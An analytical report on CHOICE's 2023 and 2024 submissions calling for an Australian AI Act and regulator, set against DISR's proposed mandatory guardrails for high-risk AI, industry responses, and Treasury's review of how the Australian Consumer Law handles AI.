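# CHOICE's submissions on safe and responsible AI and mandatory guardrails in Australia

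## CHOICE, the two consultations and the law already in force

CHOICE is Australia's largest consumer advocacy group. In August 2023 and October 2024, it asked the federal government for an artificial intelligence (AI) Act and a specialist regulator to enforce it. It made these requests in submissions to two consultations by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR), which was assessing whether Australia's existing laws were adequate for AI. Australia had no AI statute at the time, so a company that used AI on its customers was subject to the same general laws as any other company, chiefly the Privacy Act and the Australian Consumer Law (ACL).

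CHOICE, whose legal name is the Australian Consumers' Association, was founded in 1959 and is best known for testing household products and publishing the results. Its *Submission to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Discussion Paper* (2023) describes it as an independent, not-for-profit, member-funded group that does testing, advocacy and journalism.

In June 2022, CHOICE reported that Kmart, Bunnings and The Good Guys were using facial recognition on shoppers in some of their stores. A year later, it found the same technology at large sports and concert venues. Those investigations led CHOICE into AI policy. It singled out facial recognition as a special danger in its 2023 submission and in its *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024).

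### The Australian Consumer Law

The ACL is a schedule to the Competition and Consumer Act 2010 and has applied nationwide since the start of 2011. It covers nearly every business that sells to the public, whatever technology the business uses.

Its best-known rule bans conduct in trade that misleads or deceives people, or is likely to. Intent is irrelevant, so a shop can break the rule if its chatbot gives customers wrong information about refunds.

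The ACL also bans unconscionable conduct, but this is much harder to prove. A court must find that the business acted against conscience, not just unfairly, and it can consider each side's bargaining power, any pressure or unfair tactics, and whether the customer could understand the documents. Some conduct is therefore unfair without being misleading or unconscionable. The ACL outlaws unfair terms in standard-form contracts, but in 2024 it had no general ban on unfair trading, so CHOICE kept asking for one.

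Under the consumer guarantees, goods must be of acceptable quality, match their description and suit any purpose the buyer made known, and services must be provided with due care and skill. The statute defines goods to include computer software. If goods have a major failure, the buyer can choose a refund or a replacement. If the failure is minor, the seller can usually choose to repair them.

Under the ACL, a person injured by a product with a safety defect can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. A product has a safety defect if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. If the manufacturer has no place of business in Australia, the importer is treated as the manufacturer. Ministers can also set mandatory standards for particular goods, ban goods and order recalls. A supplier that recalls a product voluntarily must notify the government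 within two days. However, the ACL imposes no general duty to sell only safe products. A business can lawfully sell an unsafe product if no standard or ban covers it, though it may later face compensation claims or a recall.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) and state and territory agencies enforce the ACL, while the Australian Securities and Investments Commission enforces parallel rules for financial services. For the more serious breaches, a court can fine a company A$50 million or more. The ACCC does not settle individual disputes, so a customer who cannot get their money back from the seller has to go to a state agency for conciliation, or to a tribunal or court.

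Apart from the standards and bans, most of this law remedies harm that has already happened. The main question for the two consultations was whether that is good enough for AI.

### The 2023 discussion paper and the interim response

Ed Husic, then the industry and science minister, opened the first consultation on 1 June 2023 with a discussion paper titled *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. In the launch press release, *Safe and responsible AI*, he accepted that Australia already had some safeguards and said it was time to consider whether they were fit for purpose. He called the task a balancing act, citing new antibiotics and fraud prevention as benefits of AI.

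*Mind the Gap*, a client note by the law firm Cornwalls, reproduces all 20 of DISR's questions. DISR asked which risks existing regulation failed to cover, whether any uses of AI should be banned outright, and how such bans would affect the technology sector and trade. It also asked whether people supported a "risk-based approach", meaning heavier duties for more dangerous uses and few or none for the rest. The last and most consequential question was whether those duties should be voluntary or compulsory, and whether they should fall on developers (the organisations that build AI systems), deployers (those that use them to supply a product or service), or both. DISR counted everything from simple rule-based algorithms to neural networks as AI, and the consultation also covered automated decisions that might involve no AI.

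Submissions were originally due on 26 July, but the consultation stayed open until 4 August. DISR received 510 submissions and published 447, according to *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee's report on AI.

In its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (January 2024), the Australian Government accepted a large part of the case that groups like CHOICE had made. It wrote that existing laws did not adequately prevent AI harms, and that the response to harms after they occurred also needed more work. It reported that submitters broadly agreed voluntary commitments from companies were insufficient, but disagreed about what should be done. Industry groups mostly wanted the government to amend existing laws or issue guidance, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or an AI Act. Submitters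 named at least ten bodies of law that might need updating or clarifying. One was consumer law, because it was uncertain whether a person who makes a deepfake (a realistic AI-made fake of someone's face or voice) could be liable for misleading conduct.

In its interim response, the government said only that it would "consider" mandatory safeguards for people who develop or deploy AI in legitimate but high-risk settings. It described its immediate task in one passage as deciding *what* mandatory safeguards are appropriate, and in a later one as deciding *whether* they are. Its firm commitments were smaller: to have the National AI Centre write a voluntary safety standard with industry, to start talks on labelling AI-generated material, and to appoint a temporary group of experts. That group, with members from law, ethics and technology, advised DISR on the next paper until the end of June.

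### The September 2024 proposals paper

On 5 September, Husic released DISR's next paper, *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024). Its language was much stronger than January's. The department wrote that the consultations had shown that the current regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. In the ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024), Kimberlee Weatherall, a University of Sydney professor who had sat on the expert group, welcomed the proposals.

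The argument for new rules was based on how AI differs from older software. AI systems can act without human involvement, spread a mistake across the economy quickly, and produce results that nobody can trace. Many existing laws, however, were written for decisions made by people, and they tend to bind the business using a system rather than its developer. An injured person may also struggle to prove what went wrong inside a system they cannot inspect. DISR therefore proposed ex ante rules, which organisations must meet before any harm occurs, as medicine suppliers already do.

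DISR's evidence did not fully support this conclusion. DISR cited many real harms, but the best-documented ones came from abroad: an Amazon recruitment tool that favoured men, a wrongful arrest in the United States after a false facial match, and a British grading algorithm that favoured students at stronger schools. These cases are good evidence that AI can hurt people, but DISR did not work through how Australian consumer or discrimination law would have handled them, so they are little help in judging whether that law would have failed.

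The guardrails would apply only to high-risk AI, which DISR proposed to identify using six principles. Under the first five, an organisation would have to consider the risk of harm to a person's human rights; to their physical or mental health or safety; to their legal position or something similarly significant, including by defamation; to groups of people and the collective rights of cultural groups; and to the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law. Under the sixth, it would have to weigh the severity and extent of all those effects.

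Some examples show where the line might fall. Software that scans CVs and determines who is suitable for a job would be high-risk. A rostering system could be, for instance if it ignored an employee's caring duties. Software that fills in payroll forms from existing timesheets probably would not. DISR also discussed retailers' use of facial recognition, which CHOICE had investigated. It noted that national retailers were trialling the technology against theft and anti-social behaviour, but did not say that this use was high-risk. It said that unlocking a phone with your face need not be high-risk, and that for other uses the answer would depend on what the operator did with the results and how they affected people's rights, so a retailer could not have told from that passage whether its own use was high-risk. The EU had listed high-risk uses in its legislation and Canada had done so in a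 bill, and DISR asked whether Australia should do the same. It also asked whether some uses should be banned.

General-purpose AI (GPAI) needed separate treatment because nobody can assess the intended use of a model that has thousands of uses. DISR defined a GPAI model as one that people can use, or adapt for use, for a variety of purposes, either directly or inside other systems, and proposed to apply the guardrails to all such models. But elsewhere in the same paper it limited the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models and asked whether a threshold of computing power, such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations, would be a better test. The difference matters because the broad definition includes small models that nobody thinks are dangerous. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* made no recommendations but listed the definition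 of high-risk AI first among the points the bank wanted clarified.

Developers and deployers of high-risk AI would have to meet ten guardrails:

1. set up and publish an accountability process
2. manage risks
3. protect systems and govern data
4. test models before release and monitor them afterwards
5. keep meaningful human oversight
6. tell people about AI decisions, AI interactions and AI-generated content
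7. let affected people challenge outcomes
8. share information along the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. pass a conformity assessment

Under the proposed guardrails, the developer of a facial recognition system, for example, would have to test its accuracy on different social groups. GPAI developers would have to attack their own models to look for dangerous capabilities, and anyone training a very large model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have to disclose the training run to the government. Developers would also have to explain a system's limits to deployers, who would have to report serious failures back to them.

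The division of work between developers and the businesses using their models would depend on who controls the model. A business that uses a model run by its developer over the internet can do little about how it was trained. One that downloads and adapts an open model has much more control, and would itself become a developer past some point that DISR had not fixed.

The seventh guardrail matters most to consumers. A person whom a high-risk system had treated badly would get a usable explanation and an internal complaints process, alongside their existing rights under the ACL, but no outside body would decide the complaint. DISR also left open who would carry out the conformity assessment, a check before release that the organisation has met its duties. It could be a government body, an independent assessor or the developer itself, and a developer's certificate for its own product would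 give buyers much less assurance than one from either of the others.

The government issued the Voluntary AI Safety Standard alongside the proposals so that businesses could start on the same practices straight away. Businesses face no penalty for ignoring the standard. Its first nine guardrails match the proposed mandatory ones, but the tenth calls for engagement with the people a system affects instead of a conformity assessment.

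### Three legal routes

Guardrails need a statute behind them, and DISR offered three ways to provide one.

The first option was to amend existing laws sector by sector. Businesses and regulators already know those laws, and the government could learn as it went. But each regulator might adopt the guardrails differently or give priority to other work, and the government could impose duties before sale only where existing law already allowed for them, as it does for therapeutic goods. DISR expected this approach to produce separate, siloed rules, with harm continuing in the gaps between them.

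The second option was framework legislation. Parliament would define high-risk AI and the guardrails in a single Act, but the Act would bind no one until other laws were amended to refer to it. Existing regulators would then enforce the guardrails with their existing penalties. This would fix inconsistent definitions, but a shared definition would not give a regulator power over a model's developer if it has none today.

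The third option was a new AI Act covering the whole economy, with duties enforceable in their own right and an independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. It was the only option that would reliably reach developers. To avoid duplication, sector laws that met or exceeded the Act's standards would take precedence, an idea the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) took from Canada's bill. The drawbacks were complexity, overlap between regulators, and the time and money needed to set up an enforcer. DISR did not choose among the three options, but its analysis leaned towards the Act. It said good drafting could reduce the complexity and overlap, and it was more critical of the gaps in the other two options.

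None of the three options would have replaced the ACL. The government had separately asked Treasury to review how well consumer law dealt with AI, and DISR expected that review to continue whichever option ministers chose.

The consultation closed on 4 October 2024, after only a month. Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024), in *Taking responsibility*, counted 275 published submissions by 17 October. CHOICE's submission, dated 4 October, backed the principles and all ten guardrails, and chose the option of an AI Act.

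## CHOICE's case for an AI Act and a dedicated regulator

CHOICE first asked for an AI Act in August 2023, just over a year before DISR offered one as an option. CHOICE was then designing a system from scratch. By October 2024 it was responding to a detailed government proposal, and it dropped some of its earlier ideas and added a few new ones.

| Request | August 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
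| AI law | Economy-wide law with risk tiers and a legal definition of AI | New AI Act containing the ten guardrails |
| Consumer rights | AI must be safe, fair, reliable, transparent and accountable | A clearer role for ethics and rights in the guardrails |
| General-purpose AI | No separate request | All of it high-risk |
| Bans | Prohibitions within the high-risk tier | A separate banned category, with three examples |
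| Regulator | AI Commissioner, possibly housed in the ACCC | Standalone AI Commissioner |
| Regulator's powers | Civil and criminal penalties, a public register of impact assessments, and intervention against harmful products | Civil and criminal penalties, and rule-making where appropriate |
| Complaints | Digital ombudsman with power to decide complaints | Digital ombudsman to handle complaints |
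| Existing laws | Privacy reform, a general safety provision and a ban on unfair trading | The same three reforms |

### Rights, risk tiers and bans

Under the 2023 plan, only existing laws would apply to low-risk uses of AI, while high-risk uses would be restricted or banned. CHOICE also wanted the legislation to include five consumer rights, based on Australia's voluntary AI Ethics Principles and a similar American list. AI systems would have to be safe, free from unlawful discrimination and regularly monitored for accuracy. People would have a right to know when and how a business was using AI, and to give or withdraw consent. High-risk systems would need human oversight and a person accountable for them, and anyone harmed would have a right to compensation.

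The consent rule may have been the most demanding of these. Shoppers can avoid a camera at the door only by shopping elsewhere, so a real right to withdraw consent would probably have ended most facial recognition in shops.

In 2024, CHOICE no longer listed the five rights. It accepted DISR's principles for identifying high-risk AI, which it thought would catch future uses better than a list, but wanted them to address risks to First Nations people more specifically and to refer to the AI Ethics Principles. It reasoned that because Australia has no human rights framework comparable to those in the EU, the United States and Canada, putting the ethics principles into law might achieve some of the same results.

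CHOICE also wanted the guardrails to specify when developers and deployers should consider suspending or shutting down a system. DISR's guardrails already required organisations to manage risk, but CHOICE worried that companies would always look for another way to reduce a risk and never ask whether the system should be running. A company that kept a high-risk system running would have to justify that decision to regulators and the public. This is a sensible addition, but CHOICE proposed no threshold for shutting a system down, so companies would still have made the initial judgement themselves.

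CHOICE gave three examples of AI practices for its banned category: facial recognition, social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or characteristics) to deny services or discriminate, and intentionally manipulative AI, especially if aimed at vulnerable people. The government could add or remove practices after consultation.

Facial recognition had therefore moved from "high-risk" in 2023 to the proposed banned list in 2024. This was partly a change of label. CHOICE's 2023 high-risk tier included prohibitions, but DISR used "high-risk" for AI that would remain legal if it met the guardrails, so CHOICE needed a separate category for bans. The 2024 request was also broader than CHOICE's evidence. Its investigations concerned businesses that scan everyone who walks in. CHOICE adviser Rafi Alam added in its 2023 opinion piece, *This is what Australia needs to do to regulate AI*, that experts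 had found the technology startlingly inaccurate, especially for people with disabilities and people of colour. The 2024 list covered all facial recognition, without exceptions. Read literally, it would ban unlocking your own phone with your face, a use that DISR had said need not be high-risk.

CHOICE said a banned category would align Australia with Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, but that article is much narrower on facial recognition. It prohibits particular uses, such as building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, and restricts live facial recognition by police in public places. A ban on scanning customers without their consent would have fitted CHOICE's findings better.

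The technology industry partly shared CHOICE's position on the other two practices, manipulation and social scoring. The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) included both in a "blacklist", along with predictive policing based solely on profiling and emotion recognition used to punish workers or students. The list did not include facial recognition. The association was unclear about whether it wanted to prohibit these uses or just treat them as high-risk, but it accepted that a short list of specific practices could be useful.

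There was much less agreement about general-purpose AI. CHOICE wanted all of it treated as high-risk, and suggested that some uses might need banning. AIIA objected that this would catch customer service chatbots and small language models used for non-critical tasks. AIIA wanted a test of "imminent harm" for every system, which would exclude many of them. For example, a pricing algorithm that slightly overcharges older customers for years may never cause imminent harm, but could still cost them a great deal in total.

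The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the financial regulator, also supported applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models, and it argued the point better than CHOICE did. Like DISR, ASIC thought that a test of intended use does not work well for a model with unpredictable uses. This answers the objection that not all such models are dangerous, but not the objection about cost. A small model might have many possible uses and little ability to cause serious harm in any of them.

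### The AI Commissioner and the digital ombudsman

CHOICE wanted a specialist regulator because it thought AI and the harm it causes were too complex for a general one. The proposed AI Commissioner would be able to demand information, investigate systemic problems, publish reports, issue warnings and infringement notices, and seek civil and criminal penalties. Businesses operating high-risk AI would have to send the Commissioner an assessment of the risks and what they had done about them, and details would go on a public register.

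The Commissioner would work alongside the existing regulators. CHOICE urged the ACCC and ASIC to use their current powers against harmful AI straight away, and suggested the Commissioner could run a forum for them and for the privacy, online safety and human rights regulators.

CHOICE's most unusual proposal was to let the Commissioner intervene in the market before a court had found any wrongdoing. CHOICE suggested copying ASIC's product intervention power, which covers financial and credit products. According to ASIC's *Product intervention power* (2020), ASIC can act if a product has caused, or is likely to cause, significant consumer detriment, even if the company has obeyed every law. ASIC must consider the nature and extent of the harm, the financial losses and the effect on consumers. The harm need not be financial, and it can be a large loss for a few people or a small loss for many.

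ASIC publishes its proposed order and consults the people it would affect. The order can apply to a named company or to a whole class of products. It might restrict who can buy a product, change how companies market it, remove a feature or ban sales entirely. An order applies only to future sales and lasts for up to 18 months, unless the minister approves an extension or makes it permanent. Companies that breach it face civil or criminal penalties.

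One example is the ban on selling binary options to ordinary investors. Binary options are all-or-nothing bets on things like price movements. The ban began in May 2021, and ASIC needed the minister's approval to extend it past October 2022. ASIC later extended it to October 2031, saying it had been fully effective in preventing those investors from losing money on the product in Australia.

ASIC's power to make these orders is a good precedent for acting quickly, but it would need redesigning for AI. The orders protect people who acquire a product. In many of CHOICE's examples, the person harmed never bought the AI, such as a shopper who walked past a shop's facial recognition system. Restricting future sales would also leave existing systems running. An AI version would have to cover a system's continued use and protect people who were not its customers. CHOICE did not work through these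 differences, and it did not repeat the request in 2024. That year it asked for a "full range of regulatory powers", which could include this one, and for rule-making or advisory powers to keep the guardrails up to date.

ASIC preferred to leave the guardrails with existing regulators. It agreed that Australia needed ex ante rules for high-risk AI, and conceded that a new Act and regulator would probably fix gaps in coverage along the AI supply chain. But it thought that adding a regulator, or widening the remit of an existing one, would blur the boundaries between regulators and make it harder for consumers to work out where to complain. ASIC has an obvious interest in keeping its remit, but the concern is fair, because someone refused a loan by an algorithm might have a complaint under credit, discrimination and privacy law and the new AI Act all at once.

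CHOICE proposed a digital ombudsman to address that problem, an idea it took from the ACCC. People could bring any online complaint to one place without first working out which law the business had broken, and the ombudsman would refer complaints to other bodies where appropriate. In 2023, CHOICE said explicitly that the ombudsman should also have the power to determine complaints, but in 2024 it asked only for a body to "handle" them. An ombudsman that could only pass complaints on would make them easier to lodge without giving anyone a decision.

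There was some evidence that consumers needed a digital ombudsman. The Consumer Policy Research Centre (CPRC), a not-for-profit think tank, reported in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023) that half of Australians did not know where to get help with a company's use of their personal information. CPRC saw possible merit in an ombudsman, but first wanted the government to study what disputes people were having. Such a body is practicable, since licensed financial firms dealing with retail customers must already belong to an external dispute resolution scheme, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority.

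### Why CHOICE wanted a new Act

CHOICE started from the view that businesses could not regulate themselves. In 2023 it cited leaked documents suggesting that Uber had knowingly launched illegally in Australia, and Meta's loss in an EU court in a competition case about data. These examples are good reasons to distrust voluntary promises, but they are weaker evidence for an AI Act because existing laws already applied in both cases. If anything, they support CHOICE's other request, for regulators with enough money and power to enforce the rules.

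Second, CHOICE argued that sector-specific law leaves gaps. A health or finance start-up might not fit neatly into an existing sector, and a company could design its product to fall outside the rules. CHOICE therefore rejected DISR's first option, which was to amend laws sector by sector. Like DISR, it expected regulators to have different priorities, and it warned that consumers would be protected in some markets but not others while Parliament amended the laws one by one.

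CHOICE thought framework legislation, the second option, could leave gaps too, because existing regulators would have to apply it through their own laws. It contrasted the task of regulating AI with that of the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, which made existing regimes more consistent by providing standard enforcement powers that other Acts can adopt. CHOICE thought AI needed new rules and new methods of enforcement. It also thought a single Act would be easier for later governments to update.

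The Productivity Commission's *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) came to the opposite conclusion. The commission, the government's independent economic adviser, wanted ministers to try enforcing existing laws first, then amending them, and to write new ones only if a gap remained and the benefits exceeded the costs. It argued that the scope of a new AI Act would depend on how courts interpreted it, and that different regulators might have overlapping rules. It also argued that if regulators lacked the money or skills to deal with AI, the government could fix that without a new Act.

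This is a strong reply to CHOICE's complaint about regulators' priorities. It is less convincing on general-purpose models, where the commission advised the government to wait and see what harms emerged. Waiting works if the harms start small and are reversible. CHOICE wanted rules before release, arguing that nobody could foresee some of the harms and that such rules were more likely to prevent them.

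CHOICE also argued that Australia already has separate Acts for other risky industries, citing medicines, civil aviation, insurance and gene technology. The first three comparisons are only partly helpful. An aircraft regulator can easily identify what it regulates, while AI is used in aircraft, hospitals, banks and shops, which already have their own regulators. Gene technology is a closer match because its Act covers a technology used in several sectors, including farming and medicine. The Act shows that a specialist regulator can work beside sector regulators. But genetically modified organisms are much easier to identify than software that might count as AI.

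Several other groups supported CHOICE's preferred option. The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network wanted a whole-of-economy approach with a capable, independent regulator, and the Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) also recommended a new Act. The think tank Per Capita also called for an AI Commissioner in its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024).

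CPRC, one of CHOICE's closest allies, wanted some AI-specific rules, including mandatory labelling, but thought stronger consumer and privacy law should be the foundation. It warned that without this foundation, a special AI regime would be hard for consumers to navigate and would encourage businesses to exploit the differences between regimes. CHOICE wanted the same reforms to consumer and privacy law, so the two groups disagreed mainly about emphasis. But CPRC's warning would have applied to CHOICE's plan if Parliament had passed the AI Act and left the other reforms for later.

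### What the surveys found, and the question of cost

CHOICE supported its case with two of its own national surveys. In June 2023 it surveyed 1,087 households, with quotas for age, gender and location. It found that 71% were concerned about businesses using their data in automated decisions, and over half about its use to personalise products and marketing.

The second survey was more directly about regulation. CHOICE questioned 1,058 households online between 16 January and 5 February 2024, again with quotas, and weighted the results to match the 2021 census. The shares who agreed with its five statements were:

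- 78%: businesses should have to ensure their AI is fair and safe before releasing it
- 77%: the government should require businesses to assess the risks before release
- 75%: the government should require businesses to prevent those risks before release
- 69%: the government should have an independent third party assess the risks
- 80%: businesses should let customers speak to a person if they are unhappy with an AI decision

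These figures are good evidence that few Australians want businesses left entirely to their own judgement. But it is hard to disagree with making AI fair and safe, and people tend to agree with survey statements. The statements, as CHOICE reported them, did not mention higher prices, delayed products or extra work for small businesses, so the results do not show how much protection people would choose if it came with those drawbacks.

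The lower figure for independent assessment is more informative. Support fell somewhat when the proposal became more specific, though more than two-thirds still agreed. The eight-point gap between support for requiring businesses to assess risks and support for independent assessment is probably real, since a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

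None of the five statements mentioned an AI Act or an AI Commissioner either. Someone could agree with all of them and still want the ACCC to enforce the rules under existing law. The surveys support the guardrails much better than they support CHOICE's preferred way of enacting them.

Industry groups repeatedly raised concerns about cost. Ai Group, a national employer organisation, warned in its *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024) that small firms might have to hire compliance staff or consultants and spend less on research. But it accepted that compliance could help small firms win customers and enter new markets, and it called the inclusion of general-purpose models "understandable". It preferred a blend of the sector and framework options.

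Retailers were more hostile. The Australian Retailers Association's *Mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) called mandatory guardrails "problematic" and said they would duplicate existing law and discourage small businesses from using AI. If the government insisted on them, the association would accept a framework but not a new Act. It also argued that a retailer using somebody else's AI has little or no influence over its risks. This is reasonable for a shop that pays for a standard chatbot, but it is a poor defence of facial recognition, because the retailer decides whether to install the system, whose faces to put on the watchlist and how staff should respond to a match.

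Neither business group nor AIIA estimated what the guardrails would cost, and CHOICE did not estimate how much harm they would prevent. The Productivity Commission was right that ministers needed both estimates. It also wanted ministers to compare AI with the alternatives, such as human drivers who sometimes crash, rather than with a world without risk. CHOICE made no such comparison, though in 2023 it asked for human oversight of high-risk systems, which assumes that people will sometimes correct the systems' mistakes.

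### The Canadian and European models

In both submissions, CHOICE cited Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and the EU's AI Act as models, and warned that Australia risked falling behind other countries. AIIA thought the EU's Act was a bad model for Australia. Its claim that the Act's definition of AI could cover a spreadsheet's auto-sum function is unconvincing, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Its objection to the Act's use of computing power to identify the riskiest models is stronger, because a model's size is only a rough guide to what it can do.

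The Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister prorogued Parliament and ended all unfinished government bills. Parliament had not rejected the bill's design, but CHOICE could no longer use Canada as an example of a country moving ahead with a general AI Act.

Canada has since turned to narrower laws. In June 2026 its government published a national AI strategy. According to *Canada's AI for All Strategy* (Promislow, Burns and colleagues, 2026), it treats public trust as the foundation for adopting AI. The same month, the government introduced a long-awaited privacy bill and a bill to ban under-16s from social media (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June, would also impose a duty to act responsibly on companies behind AI chatbots. In *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*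 (Ridder, 2026), one safety advocate said the bill's effectiveness would depend heavily on the details.

Canada may still get something like the regulator CHOICE proposes. In September 2026 its AI minister, Evan Solomon, affirmed that the country would have a technology super-regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*). However, the regulator would start with online safety, and a duty on chatbot companies would not help a shopper misidentified by a camera.

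The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties on developers of general-purpose models followed that August. The duties on high-risk systems, which most resemble Australia's proposed guardrails, were due to start in August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in most cases until as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. So there is still little evidence from Europe about whether such duties reduce harm or what they cost.

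## Whether existing consumer law is enough

CHOICE thought the ACL already covered some AI harms, and it wanted the ACCC to enforce the law against them. But it also thought the ACL had known gaps that AI would make worse. It argued this most fully in *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, a submission to Treasury dated 19 November 2024, which it wrote with CPRC, the Australian Communications Consumer Action Network and three legal centres.

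The six groups accepted that a business probably breaks the existing rules on misleading conduct if it lies about what its AI can do, and may break them if its virtual assistant recommends something unsuitable or costly. They pointed to the US Federal Trade Commission, which had recently penalised the company DoNotPay for falsely claiming that its AI could replace human lawyers. They wanted the ACCC to bring similar cases where necessary, and to have enough money to do so.

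Two of their ten recommendations were broad new rules: a ban on unfair trading practices and a general safety provision. They also asked for consumer guarantees specific to software, a review of the terms "good", "service" and "supplier", and penalties for businesses that breach the guarantees. The other five were funding for the ACCC, an ACCC market study of AI products, regular reviews of the ACL, the digital ombudsman, and matching changes to financial services law. The groups saw the two new rules as a backstop for cases that privacy law or any future AI guardrails failed to cover.

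### Treasury's review

Treasury opened its review on 15 October 2024, eleven days after the guardrails consultation closed. Treasury received 53 submissions and also held two roundtables. Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025), the final report, came out a year later with six findings:

1. The ACL's principles are generally well adapted to the risks of AI.
2. It is uncertain whether some AI products are goods or services, but a clearer definition of goods and better guidance could help.
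3. The existing remedies and liability rules are still appropriate, though Parliament could clarify who counts as a manufacturer.
4. Manufacturers' legal defences are still broadly appropriate, but may need technical changes for products that manufacturers control after sale.
5. AI does not require specific changes to the ACCC's powers.
6. Australians have similar protection to consumers in the EU, the UK and Singapore, and in some cases better.

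The ACL sets broad standards, such as "acceptable quality", without naming particular technologies. Treasury argued that the law can therefore cover products that did not exist when Parliament passed it. Detailed rules, it argued, are clearer at first but go out of date and leave gaps. Broad standards create uncertainty, but Treasury expected this to shrink as people got used to AI products and courts decided more cases.

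This is a good argument against writing a new consumer code for every technology, but a weaker one against CHOICE's main requests, because a ban on unfair trading and a duty to sell safe products are also broad principles that apply to any technology.

Treasury also replied that complicated supply chains, overseas sellers and companies that will not share evidence with customers were not problems unique to AI. It was right, but CHOICE's complaint was that AI would worsen gaps the ACL already had, and those gaps matter no less because they also affect other products, such as caravans.

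According to Treasury, most submitters thought the ACL could deal with AI. They included the Australian Finance Industry Association (AFIA), which represents lenders. AFIA's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* argued that the existing rules on transparency and fairness were sufficient, and that the government should monitor them without making AI-specific amendments. Treasury's findings were close to this view. But some submitters worried that small firms would avoid AI because a business is liable for misleading customers even if it acted honestly and its chatbot made something up. Treasury refused to reconsider that rule and said businesses must make sure their tools are fit for purpose.

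Andrew Leigh, the assistant minister responsible, said in Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025) that the review had identified "only minor tweaks". In *Fitness for purpose in a different sense*, Clayton Utz lawyers Atfield, Corsaro and Judge (2025) also saw no need for sweeping change, but they told businesses to watch for targeted reforms and test cases. Leigh's description was a little too reassuring, because Treasury had called the uncertainty about goods and services a "barrier" to applying the Australian Consumer Law to new technologies.

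### Unfair conduct and mistaken chatbots

CHOICE's strongest example of unfair conduct was personalised pricing. In 2020 it found that the dating app Tinder was charging older Australians more. A company that shows each customer the price they will pay has not necessarily misled anyone, even if an algorithm chose that price because of the customer's age. The six groups also objected to businesses that force customers to use an AI chatbot to get help.

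Treasury replied that the rules on misleading conduct apply whatever technology a business uses. It cited the penalties the ACCC won in 2022 against Trivago, a hotel comparison site whose algorithm had misled customers. That case does not help customers who were told the truth but treated unfairly. For those customers, Treasury relied on a ban on unfair trading that was not yet law. The government had already promised the ban, and introduced it to Parliament in April 2026, according to Treasury's *Banning unfair trading tricks and traps* (2026).

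The ban might not catch Tinder's pricing. Treasury described it as covering deceptive and manipulative online practices that aim to confuse or overwhelm people, and a personalised price may do neither. Age discrimination law might be more useful, and Treasury thought the best remedy for some AI harms was outside consumer law.

Subtle persuasion is another difficult area. Some submitters pointed out that it is easier to prove a business misled a customer by getting a fact wrong than by leaving something out or influencing the customer's judgement. Treasury gave the example of a shop's chatbot that recommends appliances from the shop's own range. The chatbot need not mention that a rival is cheaper unless the shop has let customers expect a comparison of the whole market. Treasury accepted that omissions could be hard to prove, but thought the burden on consumers was appropriate.

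The ACL works much better when a chatbot gets a plain fact wrong. Suppose a small shop's chatbot tells a customer that a heater is suitable for a large living room, but it is far too weak. The shop has probably misled the customer, even if the owner had no idea what the chatbot would say. The customer does not need to know how the model works, because a screenshot of the conversation is good evidence. They could claim compensation for any loss, and probably get a refund under the consumer guarantees because the heater does not suit the purpose they asked about. In a similar Canadian case, Air Canada was liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about a discount.

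The shop then has to recover its own losses. Treasury gave the example of a small business renting an off-the-shelf chatbot from a large supplier for $1,000 a month. The business would be liable to its customers for the chatbot's misleading answers. But the consumer guarantees also cover most business purchases under $100,000, so the business could seek a remedy from the supplier if the fault made the chatbot unfit for purpose.

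This may be harder than Treasury's example suggests. The supplier could argue that a chatbot which is nearly always right is fit for customer service, especially if the contract warned about mistakes. For services that people do not normally buy for personal use, the ACL also lets suppliers limit their liability to providing the service again or paying for someone else to provide it, as long as this is fair and reasonable. A shop that owed customers thousands of dollars might therefore get very little back. The unfair trading ban might not help the shop either. In mid-2026 the government was still asking whether the ban should protect small businesses when they buy as consumers, according to Gadens' *Small businesses as the next frontier* (2026).

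### Goods, services and software

The ACL protects buyers of goods more than buyers of services. Manufacturers are liable for safety defects only in goods, and ministers can recall only goods. The ACL also classifies each transaction as a whole, so if it is a sale of goods, the buyer cannot claim separately for a faulty service that came with them.

Many AI products combine goods and services. Treasury thought a home security system that stores its footage online would most likely count as a good. Purely digital products can be harder to classify. In a 2016 case against the games company Valve, the Federal Court held that downloaded software is a good, but some of the data supplied with it may not be. Treasury admitted that many consumers and businesses can't do this kind of analysis.

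David Lindsay, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, wanted a new class of digital goods with its own guarantees, according to InnovationAus' *Treasury checks in on AI’s consumer law impact*. Treasury rejected a third category alongside goods and services. It argued convincingly that a product such as a smart speaker would still combine hardware, software and an online service, and someone would still have to decide which category the whole package belonged to. Treasury preferred to add digital products to the ACL's list of goods, so that buyers and sellers could keep relying on existing case law.

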